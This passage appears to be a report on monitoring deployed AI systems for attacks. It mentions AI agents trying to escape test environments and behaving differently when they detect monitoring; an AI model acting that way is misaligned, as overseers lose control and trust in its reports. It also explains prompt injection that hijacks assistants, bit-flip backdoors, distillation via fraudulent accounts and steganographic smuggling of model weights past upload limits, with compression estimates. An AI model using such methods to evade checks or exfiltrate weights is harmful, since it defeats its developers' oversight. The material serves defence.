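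### Prompt injection and the completed task

The email that tricks the example company's assistant into forwarding contracts is a prompt injection, an attack that requires no access to the model or its training data. Vassilev and colleagues call it *indirect* when the instructions come from a third party, such as the author of an email or web page, rather than the agent's user, who is often the victim.

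The attacker can hide the text where a person won't see it, or write a short instruction that sends the agent to another page with more instructions. Researchers have shown that hidden instructions can make a model leak data by putting it in a request to a web address the attacker controls. An infected email could also contain instructions for an assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the user's address book, so the attack spreads like a computer worm.

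A hijacked agent may carry out both the user's task and the attacker's. The example company's assistant could summarise a customer's inbox perfectly and also forward the contracts to the attacker. The customer would give it a good rating, and the company would record a completed task.

Suppose the company tests the assistant on 1,000 emails, 20 of which contain hidden instructions. The assistant summarizes every email well but also obeys the hidden instructions in 10 of the 20. Its task success rate is 100%, and the attack success rate is 50%. Even if the company counted those 10 cases as failures, the overall score would be 99%. The company learns about the weakness only if it scores the emails with hidden instructions separately.

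AgentDojo, a test suite listed by Vassilev and colleagues, measures how often material from outside tools hijacks an agent. A low hijacking rate is better evidence of security than a high task success rate, but real attackers can keep changing their wording until an attack works. Vassilev and colleagues warn that current evaluations may underestimate what an attacker with more time, resources or luck could do.

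### When one wrong bit ruins a model

Performance metrics do help with some hardware attacks, and Rowhammer is a clear case. Computer memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. The attacker's program opens the same rows so rapidly that charge leaks from cells in a neighbouring row, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. This lets the attacker change data without permission to write to it.

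In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to flip bits this way in the memory of a separate graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI models. The University of Toronto team found eight bits they could flip on an Nvidia A6000 with its error correction switched off. They found none on two other Nvidia chips, the A100 and the RTX 3080.

The researchers then attacked five image-recognition models that stored each weight in 16 bits. Some of those bits hold an exponent, which sets the size of the number. Changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 typically multiplies a weight by 65,536, so a weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277. A weight that large can outweigh all the others in the calculation.

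They tried four of the flips, making 50 attempts on each model and moving the model in memory each time so that the flip hit a different weight. They reported the worst result. Two of the flips hit the top exponent bit and cut average accuracy from 71% to less than 0.1%, about the same as random guessing. The other two hit less important bits and barely changed accuracy.

Heiding and Inglis say the attack would distort AI training, but the experiments damaged finished models while they were running. The attacker also had to share the chip with the victim, which some cloud arrangements allow. Even a short accuracy test would reveal this damage within minutes, and reloading the model would normally repair it because the file on disk is intact.

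Error correction blocked this attack but slowed AI models by 3% to 10%, and it is no longer a complete defence. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) flipped far more bits by hammering the important rows harder than the decoy rows that divert the memory's built-in protection. With error correction on, an A6000 crashed about once an hour. The crashes would show up in uptime figures, since recovery in a cloud can take 20 minutes.

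Staff might still misread these errors as signs of a faulty chip. After enough of them, the chip itself reports that it qualifies for return to the manufacturer as defective. But the same kind of error let the researchers take control of the computer, because the chip kept running for about 10 milliseconds after it detected corrupted data.

### A quieter use of the same fault

An attacker who flips a single, carefully chosen bit can plant a backdoor instead of ruining the model. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues) reports that backdoors planted this way worked on 99.6% of triggered inputs and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.06%, on average. For models with compressed weights, *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li, 2025) reports 98.9% success and no average loss of accuracy.

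These figures may overstate how well the attack works. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that only about 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable, and that their positions differ from chip to chip. An attacker may be unable to flip the bit they want, and hammering also flips nearby bits, which can lower accuracy and weaken the backdoor.

Roy and colleagues therefore map a chip's weak cells first, then place parts of the model where the resulting errors will help the backdoor most. On three ordinary memory chips, their backdoors worked nearly 90% of the time, and the models stayed above 83% accurate on a standard set of small images. Clean versions of these models usually score a little over 90%, so the attack could lower accuracy by several percentage points. A company that regularly tested the running model might well notice the drop, but it would need to test the copy in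 memory, because a hash check of the stored file would still pass.

### What performance data can catch

Performance data is useful against clumsy attacks and those that aim to disrupt. It can also expose an attacker who wants to stay hidden but uses too many resources. For example, an injected instruction that gives a model a long background task will delay its answers, and stolen computing time will appear in the bill. The July 2026 outage at OpenAI drew attention to its agents' activity, but not to the full extent of that activity.

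More detailed metrics can catch some of what an average hides. The Cipher Brief describes a hypothetical insider who poisons a bank's loan model so that it rejects qualified applicants from certain neighbourhoods. Suppose those neighbourhoods supply 2% of applications and the model's accuracy there falls by 20 percentage points. Overall accuracy would fall by only 0.4 points, but measuring accuracy separately for each neighbourhood would show the 20-point drop.

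The bank would still have to know which decisions were wrong. It can see whether borrowers repay their loans, but not whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Many AI systems have this problem once they are in use, because nobody records the right answer. Their owners rely instead on speed, uptime and customer ratings, which contain even less information about tampering.

A company could also test for backdoors directly, but it would have to find the trigger. If the trigger is an ordered pair of words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 2.5 billion possibilities, and a million tests would cover 0.04% of them. Testing phrases that resemble the trigger may not help, since models with a backdoor mostly ignored such phrases in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

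Researchers have built tools that reconstruct triggers or look for signs of them inside a model, which is much faster than guessing. Most of these tools were made for image classifiers with a fixed trigger, according to the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, and newer triggers based on meaning are harder to find. The taxonomy also cites theoretical work on backdoors that no test could detect, though nobody has shown that they are practical.

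### Drift or attack?

When performance figures do change, the cause is often innocent. Customers ask about new products or spammers change their wording, so a model trained on last year's data makes more mistakes. Engineers call this drift. It happens without anyone touching the model, whereas an attacker deliberately changes the model, its data or its inputs.

A fixed test helps staff distinguish a change in customers' needs from a change in the system. Staff keep a private set of questions with known answers and regularly run it on the live system with the same settings. If customers' needs drift, the live results get worse, but scores on the fixed test should stay about the same. If those scores fall and nobody has updated the system, something in the model, software or hardware has changed.

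| What staff see | Innocent cause | Hostile cause | First check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live accuracy falls, fixed test is steady | Customers ask about new subjects | Someone sends inputs designed to fool the model | Read a sample of the new errors |
| Fixed test falls without an update | Faulty chip or changed setting | Flipped bits or a swapped model | Reload the approved version and repeat the test |
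| Fixed test falls after retraining | Poor new data | Poisoned new data | Retrain without the newest data |
| Costs rise, accuracy is steady | Customers send longer requests | Energy-latency attack or stolen computing | Find which accounts and jobs use the extra time |

The first check won't always show whether a problem was accidental or deliberate. Reloading a model would fix a memory error in either case, so staff would also have to find out who was sharing the chip. Speed of change is an unreliable clue too, since a product launch can shift customers' requests overnight and a patient attacker can add bad data over months.

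Hostile inputs can also look like ordinary hard cases. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of fake websites that sent human analysts 4,600 images it could not classify with confidence. Researchers found that attackers had altered 100 of them to fool the detector, mostly with simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring. Because the altered images made up only about 2% of the queue, the detector would have seemed to have a routine accuracy problem.

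Retraining a model to correct for drift can give an attacker a way to compromise it. Some industrial plants use AI to detect attacks on their control systems, and engineers retrain the detector on recent sensor readings because the equipment's normal behaviour drifts as it runs. An attacker who can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors while those readings are being collected can train the detector to treat such signals as normal. The detector will miss the real attack later, and its false-alarm rate may even look better than before.

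The detector would go out of date without retraining, so the plant needs a safer way to update it. Engineers can quarantine new readings, check them against an independent instrument, and test the retrained detector on recordings of simulated attacks before switching it on. They should keep the old detector running beside the new one for a while. If the old one raises an alarm and the new one doesn't, an engineer should inspect the equipment before deciding the old detector is wrong.

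## What threat monitoring should cover

Threat monitoring means routinely checking every part of an AI platform for signs of an attacker, even when performance seems normal. For example, an engineer might inspect equipment because two detectors disagree. Monitoring relies on records of logins, file copies, payments and network connections.

NIST treats security monitoring as separate from performance monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) divides the monitoring of AI systems in use into six categories. Functionality monitoring checks that a system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks that its service is consistent. Security monitoring looks for vulnerabilities to attack and misuse. The other three categories cover how people interact with the system, whether it follows the law and how it affects society. A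 company could do functionality and operational monitoring well and still have no security monitoring.

The categories draw on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025, which brought together about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Rao and colleagues mainly describe gaps in current practice. One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Known attacks and newer guidance from the NSA and CISA show more specifically what to monitor and how.

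### Signals at each layer

| Layer | Signal | Attack it may reveal | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and machine identities | An account or key appears in a new place or does unfamiliar work | Stolen credentials, a dishonest employee | Travel, a new role, a server move |
| Access to weights | Someone reads or copies the files without an approved task | Theft or tampering | Engineers setting up a new data centre |
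| Training data and sources | A source changes owner, or many near-identical documents arrive | Poisoning | A website redesign |
| Software suppliers | An update has the wrong signature or contacts a new address | Supply-chain compromise | A new feature |
| Customer accounts and queries | Many accounts share payment details, timing or prompts | Distillation, resale of access | A large company or a university class |
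| Agents' tool use | An agent opens passwords or tools that its task doesn't require | Prompt injection, an agent exceeding its task | Debugging, a vague task description |
| Outgoing traffic | Data goes to a new destination or in unusual amounts | Exfiltration | A backup |
| Hardware and buildings | Memory errors, an opened server, a door pass used without a login | Memory attack, planted device, intruder | A worn-out chip, a repair visit |

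A record can look harmless until staff compare it with another. When an intern allegedly used Linwei Ding's card at Google, the door records alone would have looked like a normal working day, but a login from China that afternoon would have contradicted them.

Software has identities, and a company may have far more of them than employees. Saul (2026), who runs an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises companies to list these identities before an incident. The list should include API keys, service accounts and tokens that let one service act for another. Without it, staff can't tell whether an unfamiliar key belongs to an attacker or to a forgotten program.

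A stolen key works as it did for its owner, so the main sign of theft is a change in how it is used. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals, probably affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group, who stole a victim's AI keys from its software vendors. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In another case, they went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours, so a daily review of logins could have come too late.

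Access to weights is easier to monitor when it is rare. If 500 people open the files every day, nobody will notice one more, but if only 12 servers and two administrators ever need them, access by any other account or machine should set off an alarm. Anthropic has cut the number of accounts with permanent access, so this should help with detection as well as prevention.

An attacker can also run a model secretly without copying it. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, companies should pay particular attention to any channel for copying weights or running a model without monitoring. One way to detect secret runs is to compare how long each chip is in use against the jobs on record.

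In May 2025, the NSA and partner agencies, including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, issued joint guidance that covers training data. It aims to keep data secure, trustworthy and resistant to tampering, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026) reports that the advice includes tracking where data came from and using digital signatures. Like a hash check, these measures won't detect data that was already poisoned, so staff also need to check new data for odd patterns.

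Threat monitoring should also cover security breaches at suppliers. One ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, whose own systems may have shown nothing unusual. Contracts should therefore require suppliers to report breaches quickly, and a company that receives a report should replace every key it shared with that supplier.

Lists of known malicious software are less useful than they were. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation in which AI agents checked whether security products could detect its tools, then rebuilt the tools until the products no longer detected them. But the spies still had to log in, read mail and send out data, and defenders can monitor for those actions whatever tools the attacker uses.

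Under the October practices, companies should define what each agent may do and place canaries outside those limits. A canary is a decoy, such as a fake password, that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, notes that a careful human attacker may avoid a canary, while an agent issuing thousands of commands could trigger one within an hour. Canaries are cheap and should cause few false alarms, though a curious employee or a routine file scan might set one off.

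Some actions need a response before they finish. After the July 2026 incidents, Anthropic built a classifier, a model that sorts actions into categories, to monitor its hacking tests. If the model being tested tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Before that, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterward. If three of a company's runs contain a serious incident and it reviews a random 5% of all its runs, it has only a 14% chance of seeing any of the three.

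Agents may also behave differently when they detect monitoring. Rao and colleagues list deceptive behaviour as the one barrier specific to security monitoring. A company should therefore log an agent's actions to separate systems that the agent can't alter, and shouldn't rely on the agent's own account of them.

If a company blocks outgoing traffic by default, each refused connection is worth checking. Most will come from programs looking for updates, so staff can approve those destinations and investigate the rest. They can also check memory errors and opened servers against repair orders. An intruder may pose as a repair worker, so someone should confirm an unexpected visit with the person who supposedly ordered it.

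### How distillation works

Distillation campaigns show why customer accounts need monitoring of their own. The stronger model is the "teacher", and the rival's own model is the "student", which learns to reproduce the teacher's answers. For a question *x* and an answer made up of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training tries to minimise

−Σ log *q*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *q* is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the question and the answer so far. With natural logarithms, a token the student assigned a probability of 10% adds 2.3 to the total, while one at 90% adds only 0.1. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total, which makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

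The teacher model's reasoning trace, the working it produces before an answer, is especially valuable because the student model can learn a method from it, so developers often hide or summarise these traces. Rivals can also use the teacher to write new exercises for the student or grade its answers.

Distillation is usually legitimate. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models this way, and that academics often distil big companies' models for research. Anthropic uses the term "illicit distillation" for large-scale, covert copying without permission, usually through fraudulent accounts.

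### The 2026 campaigns

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of getting around this restriction with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Together, the three companies had made more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and Claude's answer.

In September, Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven Chinese developers. It published totals for five of them:

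| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges (at least) | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured. Anthropic had already accused the company in a June letter, reporting 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). That period overlaps with the one in the table, so adding the figures would count some exchanges twice.

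According to Anthropic, Alibaba's operators added the same instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning before answering. They saved the results and used them to train three versions of Alibaba's Qwen model. They mainly wanted skills in software engineering and in long tasks that a model carries out by itself.

At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts. Alibaba used two main pools of accounts. The first had nearly 5,000, and Alibaba hid their origin with home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned them, the traffic quickly moved to the second pool.

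Moonshot and DeepSeek hid their activity another way. Anthropic found that both had secretly forwarded some of their own customers' questions to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. They also saved exchanges for training. Real people had written these questions for their own purposes, so the questions themselves would have looked like ordinary use.

Both companies also found a way around Anthropic's protection for reasoning traces. Claude returned a coded reference instead of its full reasoning, so that a later request could continue from the same point. The companies saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full reasoning.

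### What gave the accounts away

Individual accounts could look ordinary. At Alibaba's peak, accounts averaged at most about 860 requests a day, which a customer's coding agent might also make. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days through a network of 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day. A per-account request limit would have missed that network unless the limit was so low that it also blocked ordinary customers.

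Investigators found the campaigns by comparing accounts. In February, Anthropic described groups of DeepSeek accounts that shared payment methods and sent similar requests in a coordinated pattern. The campaigns' prompts were also repetitive. One request for careful data analysis means little, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data.

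Other evidence linked the activity to particular companies. Technical details attached to requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's activity matched its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommended similar checks in an advisory on distillation issued on 8 September 2026. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the advisory advises companies to compare each account's usage with its subscription and to look for new accounts that immediately reach their limits. It also warns that some of the accused companies automatically remove identifying details from their requests. The clues that exposed Moonshot's staff may therefore be missing next time.

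The usual performance metrics would not have exposed any of this, because distillation leaves the model's answers unchanged. The extra requests could have slowed the service, but so could the same number from new customers. Payment disputes over stolen cards might have raised suspicion, but those go to the finance department.

### What the accused companies said

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reports that Moonshot declined to comment on the September findings, and that DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to requests sent outside business hours.

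China's Commerce Ministry has rejected the wider accusations. In a statement made after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, translated by CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry argued that Chinese models came out too soon after American ones to depend on distillation. It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day, which weakens the argument about timing, at least for improvements that need little further training.

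Some independent researchers were also sceptical. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that they saw no evidence of distillation and that some credited the model's technical innovations. They objected before Anthropic published its more detailed findings in September.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't inspect its logs. The government advisory supports Anthropic's accusations by naming five of the same developers, but the agencies may have relied partly on data from American AI companies. SecureWorld notes that the advisory gives no direct evidence for its claim that the Chinese government probably knew. There is fairly good evidence that Chinese developers collected Claude's answers on a large scale, but much weaker evidence about how far this explains the quality of their models.

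### Nine attacks among a thousand false alarms

Even a very accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose the example company handles 10 million sessions a day, 10 of them hostile. Its detector catches 90% of hostile sessions and wrongly flags 0.01% of innocent ones. Each day it will find nine attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so less than 1% of its alarms will be real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, checking them all would require 21 people working eight-hour shifts every day.

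A hostile session is 9,000 times as likely as an innocent one to set off this detector (0.9 / 0.0001). But there are a million innocent sessions for each hostile one, so on average the detector raises 9 real alarms for every 1,000 false ones.

A second signal can help a great deal. Suppose it also catches 90% of hostile sessions but wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. It would be useless alone because it would raise about 100,000 false alarms a day. The table shows the results if staff investigate only the sessions that both signals flag.

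| Rule for raising an alarm | Attacks found per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector only | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Both, if their errors are independent | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |
| Both, if the second repeats 20% of the first's false alarms | 8.1 | 200 | 4% |

The last row is often more realistic, because the same innocent behaviour can set off both signals. For example, a customer who travels may log in from a new country and use an unfamiliar network. A payment record and a prompt pattern make a better pair because they are more likely to raise false alarms for different reasons. Requiring both signals also misses about one more attack a day, so one signal should be enough to raise an alarm for the most dangerous actions, such as copying weights.

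Staff can combine alarms from different accounts when investigating a campaign. If 100 suspicious accounts share a payment card, one analyst can handle them as a single case. This saves work, and the shared card is evidence that the alarms aren't 100 separate false alarms.

Staff still have to decide which alarms to examine first. A simple way is to rank each alarm by the chance that it is real multiplied by the harm if it is. A 2% chance of a theft of model weights that would cost $500 million is an expected loss of $10 million. A 50% chance that someone has stolen $10,000 of computing is an expected loss of $5,000, so staff should examine the possible weight theft first, even though it is less certain. The estimates will be rough, but the order may be clear even if they are wrong by a factor of ten.

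Analysts who see hundreds of false alarms may start to dismiss real ones. Anthropic found this problem in its training environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise and earn scores. Automated monitors flagged flawed environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, so those environments stayed in training too long. Anthropic is now tightening its rules for dismissing a flag.

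A company can measure how often its analysts dismiss real attacks by planting harmless test attacks among the real alarms. If analysts dismiss three of 20, they may be missing around 15% of real attacks of that kind, though 20 tests give only a rough estimate. The October practices advise companies to have people and AI systems try to defeat their monitors.

### Responding to a real attack

Staff first need to identify the type of incident. In an ordinary cybersecurity incident, someone attacks a system or its data. The October practices add the "SI control incident", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and break its operator's limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an agent obeying a prompt injection does not fit this definition, because an attacker instructed it. The July attack on Hugging Face would fit, but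 the email assistant that forwards contracts would not.

Investigators may need days to tell the two apart, so the first steps shouldn't depend on the answer. Saul recommends deciding in advance what staff can isolate without stopping the whole service, and what it would cost to do nothing. For the example company, a plan might look like this:

| Discovery | Shut off first | Evidence to keep | Who needs to know |
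|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger is using a customer's key | The key | Requests, times and network addresses | The customer |
| An agent obeyed a hostile email | Its permission to send messages | The email, the agent's actions and the model version | The customer and anyone whose data it sent |
| Someone made an unapproved copy of the weights | The account involved and outgoing connections | Access records and copies of the affected machines' memory and disks | Senior managers and the authorities |
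| Training data may contain poison | The training run | The data, its source and saved versions of the model | Every team that used the data |

A company needs to act fastest when data may be leaving its systems. With distillation, it can be better to hold off until investigators have linked the accounts involved, since a rival that loses one account can open another. Anthropic, for example, tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting against them as a group. The rival can keep collecting the model's answers in the meantime, so a company should set a deadline for acting.

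The advisory on distillation also suggests giving suspected accounts worse answers without telling them. A rival that didn't know would waste time training on poor data. But a hospital or a university researcher flagged by mistake might also rely on the worse answers. A company should at least reserve this for accounts flagged by several independent signals, and never use it where a bad answer could hurt someone. Openly limiting or closing an account gives an innocent customer a chance to object.

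Shutting off a computer can destroy evidence, because its memory may hold an attacker's program that was never saved to disk. Staff should try to disconnect the machine from the network and copy its memory before switching it off. The October practices also advise companies to keep the model weights and the environment where an incident happened, as far as investigators need them. Each saved copy of the weights needs the same protection as the original.

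Investigators also need to link records from different systems. Rao and colleagues identify scattered logs as a barrier to monitoring, because one request may pass through many machines. If those machines recorded the same ID number for each request and kept their clocks in sync, investigators could follow a request from the customer's login to the agent's last action. The SANS Institute advises testing an AI model for hidden behaviour before using it to read the logs.

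One person should lead the response and see all the evidence, unlike the leaders of OpenAI's response in early July. Under the October practices, companies should also have a plan for shutting agents down if monitoring fails or someone tampers with it. Before restarting them, staff should check that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown controls work.

Companies must then notify CISA if the law requires it. The practices also ask them to tell NIST and the NSA voluntarily about control incidents and near-misses, and to inform the public as early as feasible. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a stricter rule that would require developers to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. This could help officials warn other companies while an attack is still under way. The first report would often be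 incomplete, so developers should be able to correct it without penalty.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans to revise SP 800-61, NIST's main guide to incident response, and possibly to add a second part on AI misuse and malfunctions. NIST is also considering new advice on which records companies should keep.

### The cost to privacy

A company has to monitor many innocent people to find a few attackers. Customers may tell a chatbot about an illness or a divorce, and employees may not want their employer to study everything they do at work. Stored conversations and staff records are also a new target for thieves.

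Anthropic's investigation of Moonshot shows how much a monitoring team can see. Moonshot had forwarded its customers' requests to Anthropic, which found in them surveillance records about one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. It also found an engineer's live passwords for several Chinese companies. The engineer thought the material was going to Kimi and had no way of knowing that Anthropic would receive it.

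Rao and colleagues cite research showing that the times and details of an agent's actions can be enough to identify its user, even without names. They also note that companies may be unable to share activity logs legally without the consent of the people in them.

But keeping no records makes some attacks almost impossible to investigate. Some customers have agreements that their provider won't store their conversations, and Anthropic says researchers linked to hostile states have abused such agreements to hide their work. A reasonable compromise is for providers to keep basic account and security records for everyone, and offer unrecorded conversations only to customers whose identity they have checked.

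A company can also limit how often people read private material. Monitoring can start with payment details, timing and the number of requests, which are less intimate than conversations but can still reveal a lot. Software can then examine suspicious sessions before any person does. Better detection would also protect privacy. In the earlier example, analysts using only the first detector would read about 365,000 innocent sessions a year, and requiring a second independent signal would cut that to about 3,650.

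Some tools, such as Anthropic's Clio, summarise patterns across many users without showing individual conversations. This could reveal a sudden rise in one kind of request. As Rao and colleagues point out, such tools give up detail for privacy, and Clio can't be certain what a user intended. Analysts will therefore still need to read some conversations in serious cases. The company can require a second person's approval, record who read what, and delete unflagged conversations after a fixed period, such as 30 days.

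Similar limits should apply to monitoring staff. An employer can closely monitor access to model weights and other protected systems without reading private messages or tracking people at home. It should tell employees what it records and forbid managers from using security data to judge employees' performance. An employee who sets off an alarm by working late or visiting family abroad should get a chance to explain before the security team tells their manager.

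## Detecting model weights in outgoing traffic

A server that runs a model has to send answers to customers, so the company can't block them. An intruder who controls the server could use those answers to smuggle out the model's weights. The intruder would choose between equally natural words, such as "begin" and "start", according to the data to be sent, and an accomplice with a customer account would decode the choices. Hiding data in ordinary-looking material is called steganography. It may not set off any of the usual alarms, because the traffic goes to real customers in normal amounts.

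One defence is to limit outgoing data, as in the SL5 draft. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 proposal from the AI safety group Redwood Research, suggests limiting a server's uploads to little more than its customers need. It gives about a 60% chance that this would be a useful line of defence if developers also compressed the model's answers. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes similar limits on the company's own outgoing traffic.

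Upload limits alone may not delay the theft of model weights for long at a busy data centre. A comment on *Text compression can help secure model weights* estimates that a data centre sends out 1 to 10 terabytes (TB) of text a day and that a leading model's weights take up 1 to 10 TB. If the two amounts are equal, one day's text output is large enough to hold a full copy of the weights.

### How long a leak takes

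Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate the number of days a thief needs as

*T* = (*M* × *c*) / (*E* × *N* × *s*)

Here *M* is the size of the model and *c* is the fraction left after compression. The bottom line is the hidden data that gets out each day: *E* is the data each account receives, *N* is the number of accounts the thief controls, and *s* is the share of that data that can carry a hidden message. If the company has a fixed chance *p* of noticing the thief each day, the thief's chance of finishing undetected is

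(1 − *p*)^*T*

Brown and colleagues apply this to a model of 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, or 3.6 TB. They assume the thief has 200,000 accounts, each receiving ten pages of text a day, and can use a tenth of that data to carry weights. The theft would then take 6,000 days. If each account also received one image a day, it would take about 118 days, because images are much larger than text. They therefore suggest separating the servers that hold the language model from those that send out finished images, audio and video.

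Compressing the weights to 1/32 of their size cuts the time needed to steal them from 6,000 days to 188. If the chance of detection is 0.1% per day, the thief's chance of success rises from about 0.2% to 83%.

Treating *p* as fixed is a simplification, since a faster leak is probably easier to notice. If the daily risk of detection rose in proportion to speed, a thief would gain nothing by slowing down, because halving the speed would halve the daily risk but double the number of days. Compression would still help by reducing the total amount to send.

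### How far stolen weights can shrink

Companies compress models to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed model to work immediately, whereas a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with more training. Brown and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced each group of weights with its closest match from a short list, then trained the rebuilt model on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of its original training data.

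At 1.15 bits per weight, the repaired model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, compared with 56.5% for the original, a relative loss of about 3%. Random weights given the same repair training scored 25.6%, about the same as guessing, so the model's knowledge came from the compressed weights. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold.

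A larger model, Qwen2-7B, did worse, falling from 70.5% to 61.2% at only sevenfold compression (2.26 bits per weight). It received 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth as much as the smaller model, so the two results don't show whether size or training made the difference. Brown and colleagues also suggest that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model might shrink 160-fold, but they measured only how closely its weights matched the originals, not how well the model worked.

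These models are all much smaller than the leading ones, and a multiple-choice exam is weak evidence about harder skills such as hacking. Many companies already store weights at 8 bits each, so reducing them to 1.15 bits would shrink them only sevenfold.

Defenders can't do much to make weights less compressible. Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, but it was only 3% to 10% harder to compress. They also tried regularly transforming the weights so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together, but a thief could largely undo the transformation.

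### Replaying answers on a trusted machine

Inference verification, which checks the output of a finished model as it runs, limits *s*, the share of the traffic that can carry hidden data. For each token it writes, the model scores every token in its vocabulary. In a common method, the software then adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same sequence. Anyone with the model, the question and the seed can therefore reproduce the expected answer almost exactly.

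The check has five steps:

1. The company records every question, answer and seed in a log that the server can't change.
2. A separate, trusted machine picks a random sample of the answers.
3. It runs each question and answer through a clean copy of the model to get the scores at every position.
4. It adds the random numbers from the recorded seed and finds the token that should have won at each position.
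5. It scores any differences from the answer the customer received, then combines the scores over many tokens.

The trusted machine can process a whole answer at once instead of generating it again one token at a time. This is often three to five times faster, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025). The machine can also check only a small sample of answers. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one.

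Honest servers sometimes produce differences as well. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many customers are using the server. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model answered the same question 1,000 times, with no deliberate randomness, and gave 80 different answers. In their own tests with a shared seed, however, more than 98% of tokens matched.

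The size of the gap between the highest total and the sent token's total helps separate rounding errors from tampering. Suppose "begin" has a total of 2.4 and "start" has 2.3, but the server sent "start". A tiny rounding error could explain that, but it would be a poor explanation if "start" had a total of −0.6. One odd token proves little either way, so the check combines results from many tokens.

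The comparison works best when the trusted machine has the same hardware as the server. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted two types of Nvidia chip as honest, the normal variation for one model grew, and small changes to its settings became harder to detect.

Companies have reasons to run this check even if nobody tries to steal their weights. From 300 tokens, Karvonen and colleagues could detect almost perfectly that a server had switched to a cheaper 4-bit version of a model. They also describe a software bug at Anthropic that made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone noticed. The check could also expose a model that an attacker had swapped or altered in memory, if the change affected the sampled answers.

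### How much can still get out

The thief can hide data only at positions where the check accepts more than one token. If it accepts two, the thief can send one bit by choosing between them. With no check, a token from a vocabulary of about 130,000 could carry up to 17 bits. If the check accepts two tokens at 2% of positions and one everywhere else, the thief can send an average of 0.02 bits per token, or about 0.1% of the maximum.

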